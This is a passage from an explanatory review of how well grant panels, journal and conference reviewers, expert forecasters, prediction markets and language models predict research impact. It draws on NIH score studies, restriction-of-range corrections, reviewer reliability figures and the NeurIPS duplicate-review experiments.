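The controls for year and section matter because older grants have had longer to gather citations and papers in some fields get more citations than those in others. Controlling for the applicant's publication record tests whether panels simply reward a good CV. That record explains some of the citation gap, but most of the gap remains, and the controls Li and Agha added afterwards changed it little. Panels therefore seem to see something in a proposal that the applicant's record doesn't show.

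It is less clear what reviewers know that helps them predict impact. They come from the same field as the people who will later cite the work, so they may be good at predicting what their colleagues will like, which needn't mean they can tell which findings are true. The patent results are some evidence of a broader skill, since a score one standard deviation worse went with 14% fewer patents, and private firms hold most of the patents that build on NIH research.

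The scores predicted exceptional papers better than ordinary ones. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of their year and 22% fewer in the most-cited 0.1%. Nearly all of this difference was among grants with the very best scores. Li and Agha's model predicts 0.05 more top 0.1% papers from a grant near the 0th percentile (the best score) than from one near the 10th, which is enough to double the average. The predicted difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles is only 0.0004.

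That doubling is the study's most encouraging result for a funder who depends on a few big successes. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, is less impressed. He notes that a proposal at the 10th percentile is close to an average funded one, and suggests that a very accurate panel's top proposal might have been ten times as likely as the average to produce such a paper. Once Li and Agha had accounted for the applicant's record, better scores also did not predict fewer weak papers, meaning those in the bottom fifth for citations.

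### The same grants, a different verdict

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. NIH had become more selective since the 1980s and now rarely funded proposals with worse scores, so the researchers wanted to know whether scores could distinguish between good proposals.

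Fang and colleagues found that panel scores barely predicted citations. The percentile, where zero is the best possible, explained about 1% of the variance. When they split the grants at 128 citations, close to the median, the more-cited half had an average percentile of 9.2 and the less-cited half 9.9. The AUC, the chance that a random grant from the more-cited half had the better score, was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 334 (17%) produced no citations at all, a strikingly high share for the top-rated grants, although some may have led to papers that did not acknowledge the grant.

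These results and Li and Agha's mostly describe the same weak relationship in different units, although they seem to conflict. The grants in the full dataset averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any controls, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54 fewer. That is 0.094 of the standard deviation in citations, which when squared means that scores explain about 0.9% of the variance. Choosing better-scored grants therefore appears worthwhile on average, but scores are nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will do, because grants with the same score vary so much.

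The teams disagreed about the cause of the association. Fang and colleagues suspected that grants with poor scores, which NIH would no longer fund, had driven the earlier result. This is unlikely, because only about 1% of the grants had scored worse than 50, and Li and Agha's curves are steepest among the best scores. The research blog Nintil makes the same objection, adding that the method behind those curves fits each stretch of scores separately, so dropping the worst grants would hardly affect the rest. Li and Agha also replied to the reanalysis in a comment.

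Fang and colleagues also suspected that scores and citations might be linked because both had changed over time. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so later grants would have had both better scores and more citations even if the panels had no foresight. Fang's team couldn't adjust their own citation figures for the year of the award. But when Li and Agha compared grants within the same year and study section, the citation gap rose slightly, from 18.6% to 19.6%.

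Clancy's best guess is that the results disagree because Fang and colleagues modelled raw citation counts, whereas he thinks logarithms suit such skewed data better. Li and Agha did not take logarithms, but their model, like one that does, estimates proportional differences. The choice matters because a few grants have enormous counts. One with 10,000 citations, and some had more, adds as much to the total variance as nearly 300 average grants. No panel will predict much of a variance like that. But a funder who depends on rare successes can't dismiss them as noise, so the 1% figure is a fair measure of how little the panels foresaw.

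Fang and colleagues went too far in concluding that scores between 3 and 20 carry no information. They based this on comparing grants at each percentile with those at the next ones down. On average, citations fell by 9.6 per point. With about 4,900 grants at each point and a standard deviation of about 600, the difference between two neighbouring points has a standard error of about 12. A real decline of 9.6 per point would therefore usually go undetected between neighbouring points, even though it would add up to 96 citations over ten points. The decline may be gentler between 3 and 20 than at the very top, but comparing neighbouring points can't show that it is zero.

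### Smaller studies

Most studies of single NIH institutes found no association between a grant's percentile score and its later citations. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Percentile Ranking and Citation Impact of a Large Cohort*, found none among 1,492 new grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Analyses of 1,755 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health and just over 400 renewals from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences found none either.

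Small samples explain only some of this. If the true correlation is 0.09, as in Fang and colleagues' data, a conventional test on 400 grants would miss it more often than not, but a test on 1,492 would detect it about nine times in ten. (Both figures assume normally distributed data, and citation counts are heavily skewed.) So the association was probably weaker in the heart and mental health grants than in NIH as a whole. When *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* extended the heart institute's sample to 6,873 grants over three decades, and counted only papers in the top 10% for their topic and year, it found a modest association.

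The figure that looks most favourable to grant panels comes from outside NIH. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) studied a biomedical programme, unnamed for contractual reasons, that funded 227 of 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006. Scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). They adjusted citations for the age of each paper and reported that scores explained 44% of the variance.

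Gallo and colleagues got the 44% figure by grouping projects with identical scores, averaging the citations within each of the 21 groups and fitting a line to the averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between projects with the same score, which a funder choosing among projects has to worry about. The researchers also compared individual projects above and below the median score. The result ($t = 2.66$ with 218 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 3% of the variance, which is better than the NIH figure but far below 44%.

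They also left out the most-cited project, which had an excellent score of 1.3, to avoid creating a false trend. Nintil objects that high-impact science consists of cases like this. One project shouldn't determine a regression line, but 30% of the projects produced 89% of the citations, so a test without the biggest success leaves out much of what the funder was paying for.

Gallo and colleagues also concluded that funders should make more and smaller awards. Their finding that a project's budget had no detectable effect on its citations supports this a little. The programme's yearly citation total also rose more than fivefold between 2001 and 2006 while its budget stayed level. This is poor evidence for their conclusion, because the number of awards rose only from 34 to 46 a year, so most of the increase in citations must have had another cause.

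### Proposals that only the stimulus paid for

None of these studies covers the proposals that panels turned down. The 2009 American stimulus act made it possible to study a small share of such proposals, because NIH used $1.7 billion of the money to fund projects that it would normally have rejected. Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared these with projects funded in the usual way.

The panels' first choices did modestly better. According to Clancy's summary, normally funded projects produced 13% more papers than stimulus projects, and the best paper from a stimulus project had 7% fewer citations. A normal project had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the 5% most cited, compared with 4% for a stimulus project. Park and colleagues also calculated the gap per dollar, which is more useful to a funder. In the passage Nintil quotes, normal projects produced 17.9% more papers per dollar, with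 12.5% higher impact.

The comparison has several limitations. Many stimulus grantees had to fit a four- or five-year plan into two years, which could have hurt their output however good the idea was. The comparison also covers all the normal projects, including those the panels rated highest, and all the stimulus ones. The difference between proposals that just made the cut and those that just missed it was probably smaller. And the stimulus proposals were near misses by NIH standards, so the comparison leaves out weaker applications, where panels might predict impact better.

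### Restriction of range

The correlation between a score and an outcome is weaker when the outcome is known only for people or proposals with good scores. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For example, a basketball scout who looked only at professional players might conclude that height hardly matters, because nearly all of them are tall and height can't explain much of the difference between them.

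Lindner and Nakamura illustrate it with a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training among all candidates, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. Anyone who had seen only the top 13% would have thought the same test nearly worthless.

NIH data have the same problem, since 97% of the funded proposals in 2007 and 2008 had scored 30 or better. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be over the full range. Let $r$ be the correlation in the restricted sample, $R$ the correlation among all applications, and $u$ the spread (standard deviation) of scores among all applications divided by their spread in the sample. Then

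$$R = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

The formula assumes that expected citations follow the same straight line over the whole range of scores, and that projects scatter around that line by the same amount everywhere. If both hold, widening the range of scores adds variation in citations that the score explains and leaves the unexplained variation unchanged.

Among the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, $r^2$ was 0.0078, so $r$ was about 0.09. The scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If the scores of all proposals were spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be $100/\sqrt{12}$, or 28.9, and $u$, the ratio of the two, would be about 5.2. The formula then gives an $R$ of about 0.42. So scores that explain less than 1% of the variance in impact among fundable proposals could explain about 17% among all proposals, which would make them a useful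 but rough filter.

The 0.42 figure shouldn't be treated as a finding, because the straight line can't hold over the full range. Funded grants averaged 291 citations at an average percentile of 14.2. A line that loses 9.6 citations per point from there reaches zero near the 45th percentile, so it would predict negative citation counts for the worse half of all applications. The real relationship must flatten out somewhere, and the scatter around it probably shrinks too, as in Gallo and colleagues' data, where worse-scored projects varied less.

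The correlation over the full range is a little over 0.2 if we assume instead that citations fall by 2% with each point, as in Li and Agha's simplest model, and that the standard deviation at each score is twice the average, roughly as it was for their grants overall. The straight-line formula also gives about 0.2 if we apply it only up to the 50th percentile. Real percentile scores stop there because committees don't discuss the remaining applications.

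The correction doesn't do well on Thorndike's pilots either. If their test scores followed a bell curve, the formula would raise the observed 0.18 to only about 0.39, well short of the true 0.64. One likely reason is that candidates either completed the training or didn't, and a yes-or-no outcome doesn't scatter evenly around a straight line.

Nobody can say which assumptions are right for NIH, because the rejected projects mostly never took place. The few poorly scored proposals that do get funded are a poor guide, because Lindner and Nakamura found that institutes hand-pick them and often negotiate changes to fix the weaknesses reviewers found. This makes the scores look less accurate than they are. Li and Agha found signs of this among the 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, where citations rose as scores got worse. But institutes also cut budgets and shortened projects more when the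 score was poor, which may have held those projects back and made the scores look more accurate than they are.

Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH centre that runs most of these reviews, so they had an interest in arguing that unimpressive correlations don't count against it. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the reviews work either. They concluded that nobody had yet properly tested whether NIH review predicts impact. A proper test would require funding proposals at random across the whole range of scores, leaving them unchanged, and judging the results by something better than citations alone.

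### Ranking or drawing lots

Fang and colleagues proposed that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that NIH then choose among these at random or according to its priorities. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue for such a "modified lottery" because panels can't rank good proposals accurately and reviewers' biases do more damage when money is scarce. By then, New Zealand's Health Research Council had already begun using a lottery to choose proposals for its Explorer Grants.

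Suppose that NIH can afford to fund half of the proposals in the top 20 percentiles and picks them by lottery. The winners' average percentile would be about 10, compared with about 5 if NIH funded the proposals in order of rank. On Fang and colleagues' own slope, that five-point difference means 48 fewer citations per grant, or roughly 15%. On Li and Agha's estimate with all controls, about 1.6% per point, it means about 8% fewer.

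A loss of 8% should matter to an agency that makes thousands of awards, if citations are any guide to value. The case for a lottery therefore depends on what it would save, which neither team measured. Panels would still have to read every proposal to find the top 20%, so they would save only the work of ranking that group. Applicants might also spend less effort polishing proposals, and reviewers' biases would have less influence on who wins.

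Both analyses support a compromise in which the funder accepts the top-scoring proposals outright and chooses among the other good ones by lottery. Li and Agha found that scores were most informative near zero, the best end of the scale, and Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better did significantly better than the rest. Keeping the top proposals out of the lottery would preserve the part of the ranking with the most evidence behind it.

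NIH makes thousands of awards, so even an AUC of 0.54 brings it a dependable gain. A small foundation that makes five awards a year would hardly notice the gain, and shouldn't pay much for a fine ranking of proposals that its reviewers all consider good.

NIH is considering coarser categories, though only in what it tells applicants. *NIH Wants to Stop Telling You Your Score* (2026), a blog post by Granted for grant applicants, describes a proposal that the agency published in August 2026 and opened for comment until 13 October. Instead of a score or percentile, applicants would learn only whether their application was "most competitive" (roughly the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or not discussed. NIH would still calculate the exact numbers.

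A lottery would also produce evidence that no study of ordinary awards can. If a funder scored every proposal, drew the winners at random from the top 40 percentiles and left their plans and budgets alone, it could compare a fair sample of proposals at the 35th percentile with one at the 5th. It could then measure how scores relate to later impact across that range instead of assuming it. For several years the funder would have to support some proposals that the panel thought mediocre, though present evidence suggests that a fair number of those would turn out well.

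## Reviewer disagreement and how reviewers treat novel work

NIH scores may predict so little partly because they depend on who happens to review a proposal, and the choice of reviewers can't predict what the project will produce. Researchers can estimate how much scores depend on the reviewers by having two sets of reviewers judge the same work, without waiting years for the results.

### How disagreement limits prediction

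The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from differences between the proposals, as opposed to differences between reviewers. Suppose a proposal's score $X$ is the sum of $T$, the average score it would get from all eligible reviewers, and $E$, the luck of drawing these particular ones. Luck is unrelated to the later outcome $Y$, so only $T$ can help predict it. If $\rho$ is the reliability, then

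$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \sqrt{\rho}\times\text{corr}(T, Y) \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

A review score can't correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of the score's reliability. If the outcome is also a noisy measure, as citations are, the limit is lower.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, drawn from a dataset of 134,991. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. At the Research Council of Norway it was 0.23, so one reviewer's score there could have a correlation of at most 0.48 with a project's eventual payoff. Averaging $k$ independent reviews raises the reliability to

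$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

But averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviewers. Suppose half of the variance in $T$ comes from a taste for fashionable topics that all the reviewers share and that is unrelated to payoff. The last column of the table shows the highest correlation the average score could then have with payoff.

| Reviewers | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Highest if half of $T$ is shared error |
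|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The average score from a hundred reviewers would agree almost perfectly with the average from another hundred, but its correlation with what they were trying to judge would still be only about 0.7. Studies of agreement can't detect this problem, because reviewers can agree just as closely when they share an error as when they are right.

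The Research Council averages about 3.5 reviews per application. It would need 11 to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good, and another funder, the Foundation Dam, would need 14. Hesselberg and colleagues found that correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, which would be cheaper than adding reviews, reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on which reviewer was judging which application.

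The calculation assumes that each proposal gets its reviewers at random. If a funder deliberately pairs a statistician with a biologist, each may spot a different real flaw. Their scores will differ, but the average may predict better than the formula allows.

### Grant proposals reviewed twice

In 1981, the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published an early test of reviewer agreement on proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They took 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals in each of three fields, chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and sent them to new reviewers by mail, as NSF did. The new reviews would have reversed roughly a quarter of NSF's decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed half, so the result was about midway between perfect agreement and chance, which may explain the Science News headline *Luck Is 50%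 of the Peer Review Process* (1981). Reviewers agreed no more in physics than in the social sciences. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad complained that the published report left out crucial details, forcing critics to guess at parts of the method.

A later simulation of NIH review had a more discouraging result. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 applications and showed no agreement about their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by two of the researchers (Carnes and Pier, 2017), measures agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement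 within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would agree.

These results can't hold exactly for NIH as a whole, because NIH scores predict citations slightly, and scores with no reliability couldn't predict anything. One reason for the difference is that the simulation compared good applications. UW–Madison, where the team worked, describes the finding as an inability to distinguish between the proposals that remain once reviewers have eliminated the weaker ones. Restriction of range applies here too, since reliability falls when proposals are similar in quality. The results are therefore evidence about how finely panels can rank good proposals, but not about whether they can recognise bad ones.

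Some studies report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of proposals to a European Union research programme, found that the expert reviewers, usually three per proposal, agreed closely even before they met. It suggests that this may be partly because most of the proposals were strong. If so, the scores may still have been unreliable, because reviewers who give every proposal a 5 out of 7 agree perfectly but don't help a funder tell the proposals apart. Among the Norwegian funders, Dam's reviewers differed least in their scores for the same application but had the lowest reliability, because nearly all of Dam's applications got similar scores.

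### Papers judged by two committees

The largest experiments come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where researchers compete to publish papers, as they do at journals in other fields. In 2014 and again in 2021, the programme chairs had two committees independently review the same sample of about 10% of submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

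| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figure of 23% for split decisions slightly understates disagreement, because it counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 26.6%. But many splits were close calls. The 23% falls to 16% if we also count it as agreement when one committee rejected a paper and the other gave it a borderline acceptance, or when one gave it a borderline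 rejection and the other an ordinary acceptance.

The committees seem to agree much more about bad papers than good ones, mostly because they accept so few. At the 2021 acceptance rate, committees choosing at random would reject 77% of each other's accepted papers and accept 23% of each other's rejected ones. The real committees did about 35% better than chance on both measures. The same arithmetic may explain much of the gap in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, where pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best.

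Agreement on the best papers matters most to a funder who depends on a few big successes. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices reflect how widely a paper will appeal as well as its merit.

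Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variance in the 2014 reviewers' scores, after correcting for harshness, was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. This may overstate how much reviewers agree. If a single review had a reliability of 0.5, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should have a correlation of 0.75. The observed correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of only about 0.3, and the 2021 figure, with about four reviewers per paper, implies about 0.26. Both are close to the Norwegian results. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and adjust their scores, and a statistical model counts the resulting agreement as independent.

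In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tried to estimate the same kind of disagreement from public reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The estimates were 20–25%, with no robust trend as submissions grew about 24-fold. Huang calls the estimates exploratory, and the method appeared to overstate consistency when checked against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

### Comparing scores with citations

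Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would be perfectly consistent. So, seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

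Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes the near-zero correlation among accepted papers to restriction of range, which probably explains part of it. If submissions' scores followed a bell curve and the top quarter were accepted, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores probably were less informative for the accepted papers, but the evidence isn't strong, and the untraced papers add further doubt.

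Disagreement between reviewers can't explain the rest of the shortfall. With a correlation of 0.55 between committees, the average score could have had a correlation of up to 0.74 with later impact across all submissions. Reviewers may have been judging something other than impact. They also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and those answers had a correlation of 0.16 with accepted papers' citations. Their confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

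Journals show a similar pattern. Clancy describes a study by Card and DellaVigna (2020) of about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals. Papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the top 2% for citations. Publication in a prestigious journal might have caused this, but Card and DellaVigna could also track rejected papers, because economists often post drafts and publish elsewhere. Rejected papers with better reviews also tended to get more citations.

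The best-known evidence against journals comes from Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), who followed submissions to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals rejected the 14 papers that later got the most citations. But these journals reject nearly everything, and if they had accepted one submission in twenty at random, they would still have missed all 14 about half the time. Editors turned down 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers. Among 89 papers rejected after review, those with better scores got slightly more citations. The journals therefore had no visible skill at finding the biggest successes, but this isn't evidence that reviewers were worse than chance.

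Rejection gives some information about how often a paper will be cited. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, papers published after a rejection gained only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. Because the comparison is within one journal, the prestige of the first journal can't explain the gap.

Some reviewers hardly try to predict impact. Clancy reports that Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) found no significant link between reviews and citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. None of the reviews they sampled mentioned likely citations, and only 6% of negative comments concerned the choice of topic. The reviewers mostly gave general impressions or criticised the argument. Since they were appraising the papers, the low correlation with citations is weak evidence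 of how well they would have done if an editor had asked them for forecasts.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments on peer review and concludes that it is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at making fine distinctions among good work. He rejects the view that peer review is highly ineffective, but the experiments can't show how accurate it is, because none of them measures a submission's true quality.

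### Novel work

If reviewers shared a dislike of unfamiliar ideas, the error would be serious because adding more reviewers wouldn't remove it. Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl tested for this dislike in an experiment published in 2016. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and assigned proposals to reviewers at random, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Random assignment meant that novel proposals didn't go disproportionately to harsh reviewers, but highly novel proposals still got lower scores.

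The experiment shows that reviewers give novel proposals lower scores, but not that the reviewers are mistaken. Novel projects may fail more often, and the researchers did not compare the scores with what the projects later achieved. Even accurate low scores could mislead a funder if the few novel projects that succeed are unusually valuable.

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) found evidence of such a pattern in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, a study of research articles from 2001. They measured novelty by whether a paper's references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers had more variable citation counts. They were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely to be among the top 1% most cited in the long run. They also tended to appear in less prestigious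 journals, and their extra citations came mainly from other fields.

This delay affects studies of peer review, most of which check scores against citations over a limited period. Many of those citations come from the reviewers' own field. If reviewers and their colleagues are both slow to appreciate novel work, low scores for it will look accurate for years, and the measured correlation could overstate how well reviewers predict lasting impact. But Wang and colleagues studied only published papers, so their results don't show how often novel proposals fail before producing a paper.

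There is also good evidence that journals favour novelty. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) measured the novelty of submissions to 49 biology and physics journals by how unusual their combinations of cited journals were. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. Novel papers that were also well grounded in conventional literature did better still. Editors favoured novel papers more than the reviewers' recommendations alone would explain. These results are compatible with the evidence from proposals, because a finished paper, unlike a proposal, can present results showing that its unusual idea worked. The evidence from proposals is therefore more relevant to a programme that has yet to produce results.

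*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no detectable link between the spread of a project's review scores and its citations in the 227 biomedical projects that Gallo and colleagues had studied. Some people hope that disagreement could reveal promising novel work, since a risky idea may attract both enthusiasts and sceptics. The sample included only funded projects, so it contained few that reviewers had strongly disagreed about.

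Review forms may also hide how reviewers feel about risk, because a single overall score combines a project's chance of success with the value of that success. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento et al., 2025) is a registered plan for a field experiment in which some reviewers use a modified form, and it contains no findings.

### Closer expertise

Funders usually look for reviewers who know a proposal's exact topic, assuming they will judge it better. These specialists don't seem to agree with each other more than other reviewers do. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to disagree less than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that expertise had no effect on how often pairs of reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. Neither result rules out that specialists predict better, since they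 may notice real problems that others miss.

Observational studies suggest that specialists predict better than other reviewers. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compared reviewers' assessments with the funded projects' later publications, citations and public attention. Assessments in general did not predict these outcomes, but those by reviewers with high expertise in the proposal's domain did. Danielle Li (2017) reached a similar conclusion about the NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them.

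Specialists can be biased for or against work in their own field. Franzoni and colleagues found that experts favoured their own domain, but reviewers in Boudreau's 2016 experiment gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. A funder therefore can't correct specialists' scores by a standard amount.

Funders choose which reviewers see which proposals, so observational studies can't fully separate the effect of a reviewer's knowledge from the effect of the kind of proposal that specialists receive. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a randomised trial in December 2025 to address this. The trial randomly assigns each participating biomedical researcher a proposal that matches their own publications either closely or less closely. They predict the project's impact, and the trial measures their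 errors against what the project actually produced. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, expected the trial to run until mid-March 2026, but no results appear to have been published as of October 2026.

The trial's minimum sample of 490 is meant to detect a difference in error of about 0.37 standard deviations. If it detects no difference, specialists could still have a smaller advantage.

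## Forecasts by experts, prediction markets and language models

Most of the reviewers in these studies were asked to appraise work, not to forecast a specific outcome. Other researchers have asked experts to predict the result of an experiment before anyone knew it. Since 2025 several teams have also tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on similar questions. Both experts and models can do clearly better than chance on some of these questions, but the questions are much easier to score than whether a research programme will pay off.

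### Experts predicting experiments

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) tested how well academic experts and non-experts could forecast the results of an experiment. Participants worked at a simple task under 15 conditions, which varied their pay or tried to motivate them in other ways, and the forecasters predicted how much effort each condition would produce. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

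The average does so well because of a piece of algebra. If $n$ people forecast a quantity whose true value is $y$, and $\bar f$ is the average of their forecasts $f_i$, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose the true value is 100. Forecasts of 80 and 130 average 105, which is closer than either. But forecasts of 120 and 150 average 135, which is farther off than 120, because both were too high.

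Experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience of similar settings were all unrelated to their forecasting accuracy. As a group, experts forecast the results themselves more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 conditions. This should worry funders, whose main task is to rank projects.

One experiment might be unusual, so pooled results are more informative. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post studies and collect forecasts of the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects the platform hosted between 2020 and 2024, using 53,298 forecasts and the results of the 66 projects that had them. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was still a good predictor of which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more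 accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Some people were consistently better forecasters than others across studies, so a forecaster's past scores are a better reason to trust their forecasts than a professorship or a confident manner, at least for this kind of question.

### Betting on replications

In a prediction market, experts bet by buying and selling a contract that pays, say, $1 if a published finding holds up when another team repeats the study. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the market's forecast is roughly a 70% chance of replication. Traders who think the price is wrong can bet against it and profit if they are right, so the price should give more weight to people who know more.

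*Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that ran prediction markets on whether 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. About half of them did, and the markets were correct for 73% (95% interval about 64 to 80%) when a price above 50% is counted as a prediction of replication. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the simple average of the experts' survey answers. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from combining many opinions rather than from betting.

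Replications are easier to forecast than new experiments because forecasters can use the original study's results. Gordon and colleagues found that the original paper's p-value, a standard measure of how surprising its data would be if there were no effect, was related to whether the finding replicated. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) found that neither prediction markets nor a survey did well at predicting the results of new experiments that tested established social science theories.

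Experts can also be badly wrong as a group. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked cancer researchers about the first six studies that a large replication project was repeating. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect. Five of the six replications had reported results by the time of the paper, and none had found a significant effect. Forecasting 75% for each of those five would give a Brier score of 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50%.

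Five replications is a small sample, but if each had had an independent 75% chance of succeeding, all five would have failed only about once in a thousand times. The failures may not have been independent, since one project ran all the replications and any weakness in its methods could have affected several of them. Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate, the opposite of what Franzoni and colleagues found for grant reviewers, possibly because specialists know more about a topic but also have more faith in its published results.

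### Experts predicting their own field's progress

AI researchers have made the opposite mistake to the cancer researchers, expecting too little of their field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One question was whether an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025, but according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), experts had given it an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

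This alone would prove little, because an 8.6% event should happen now and then. But across four questions about AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

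The same general improvement in AI drove the results on all four benchmark questions, so they amount to one case. That case can't show how well the experts would forecast in a decade of slower progress, but it is enough to show that a funder can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts are always too optimistic about their own field.

### Five experts and a trained model

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of experts and language models. A forecaster reads descriptions of two ideas with the same goal and predicts which will perform better. For example, both ideas might be ways of "jailbreaking" a chatbot (getting it to break its safety rules), and the better one would succeed more often.

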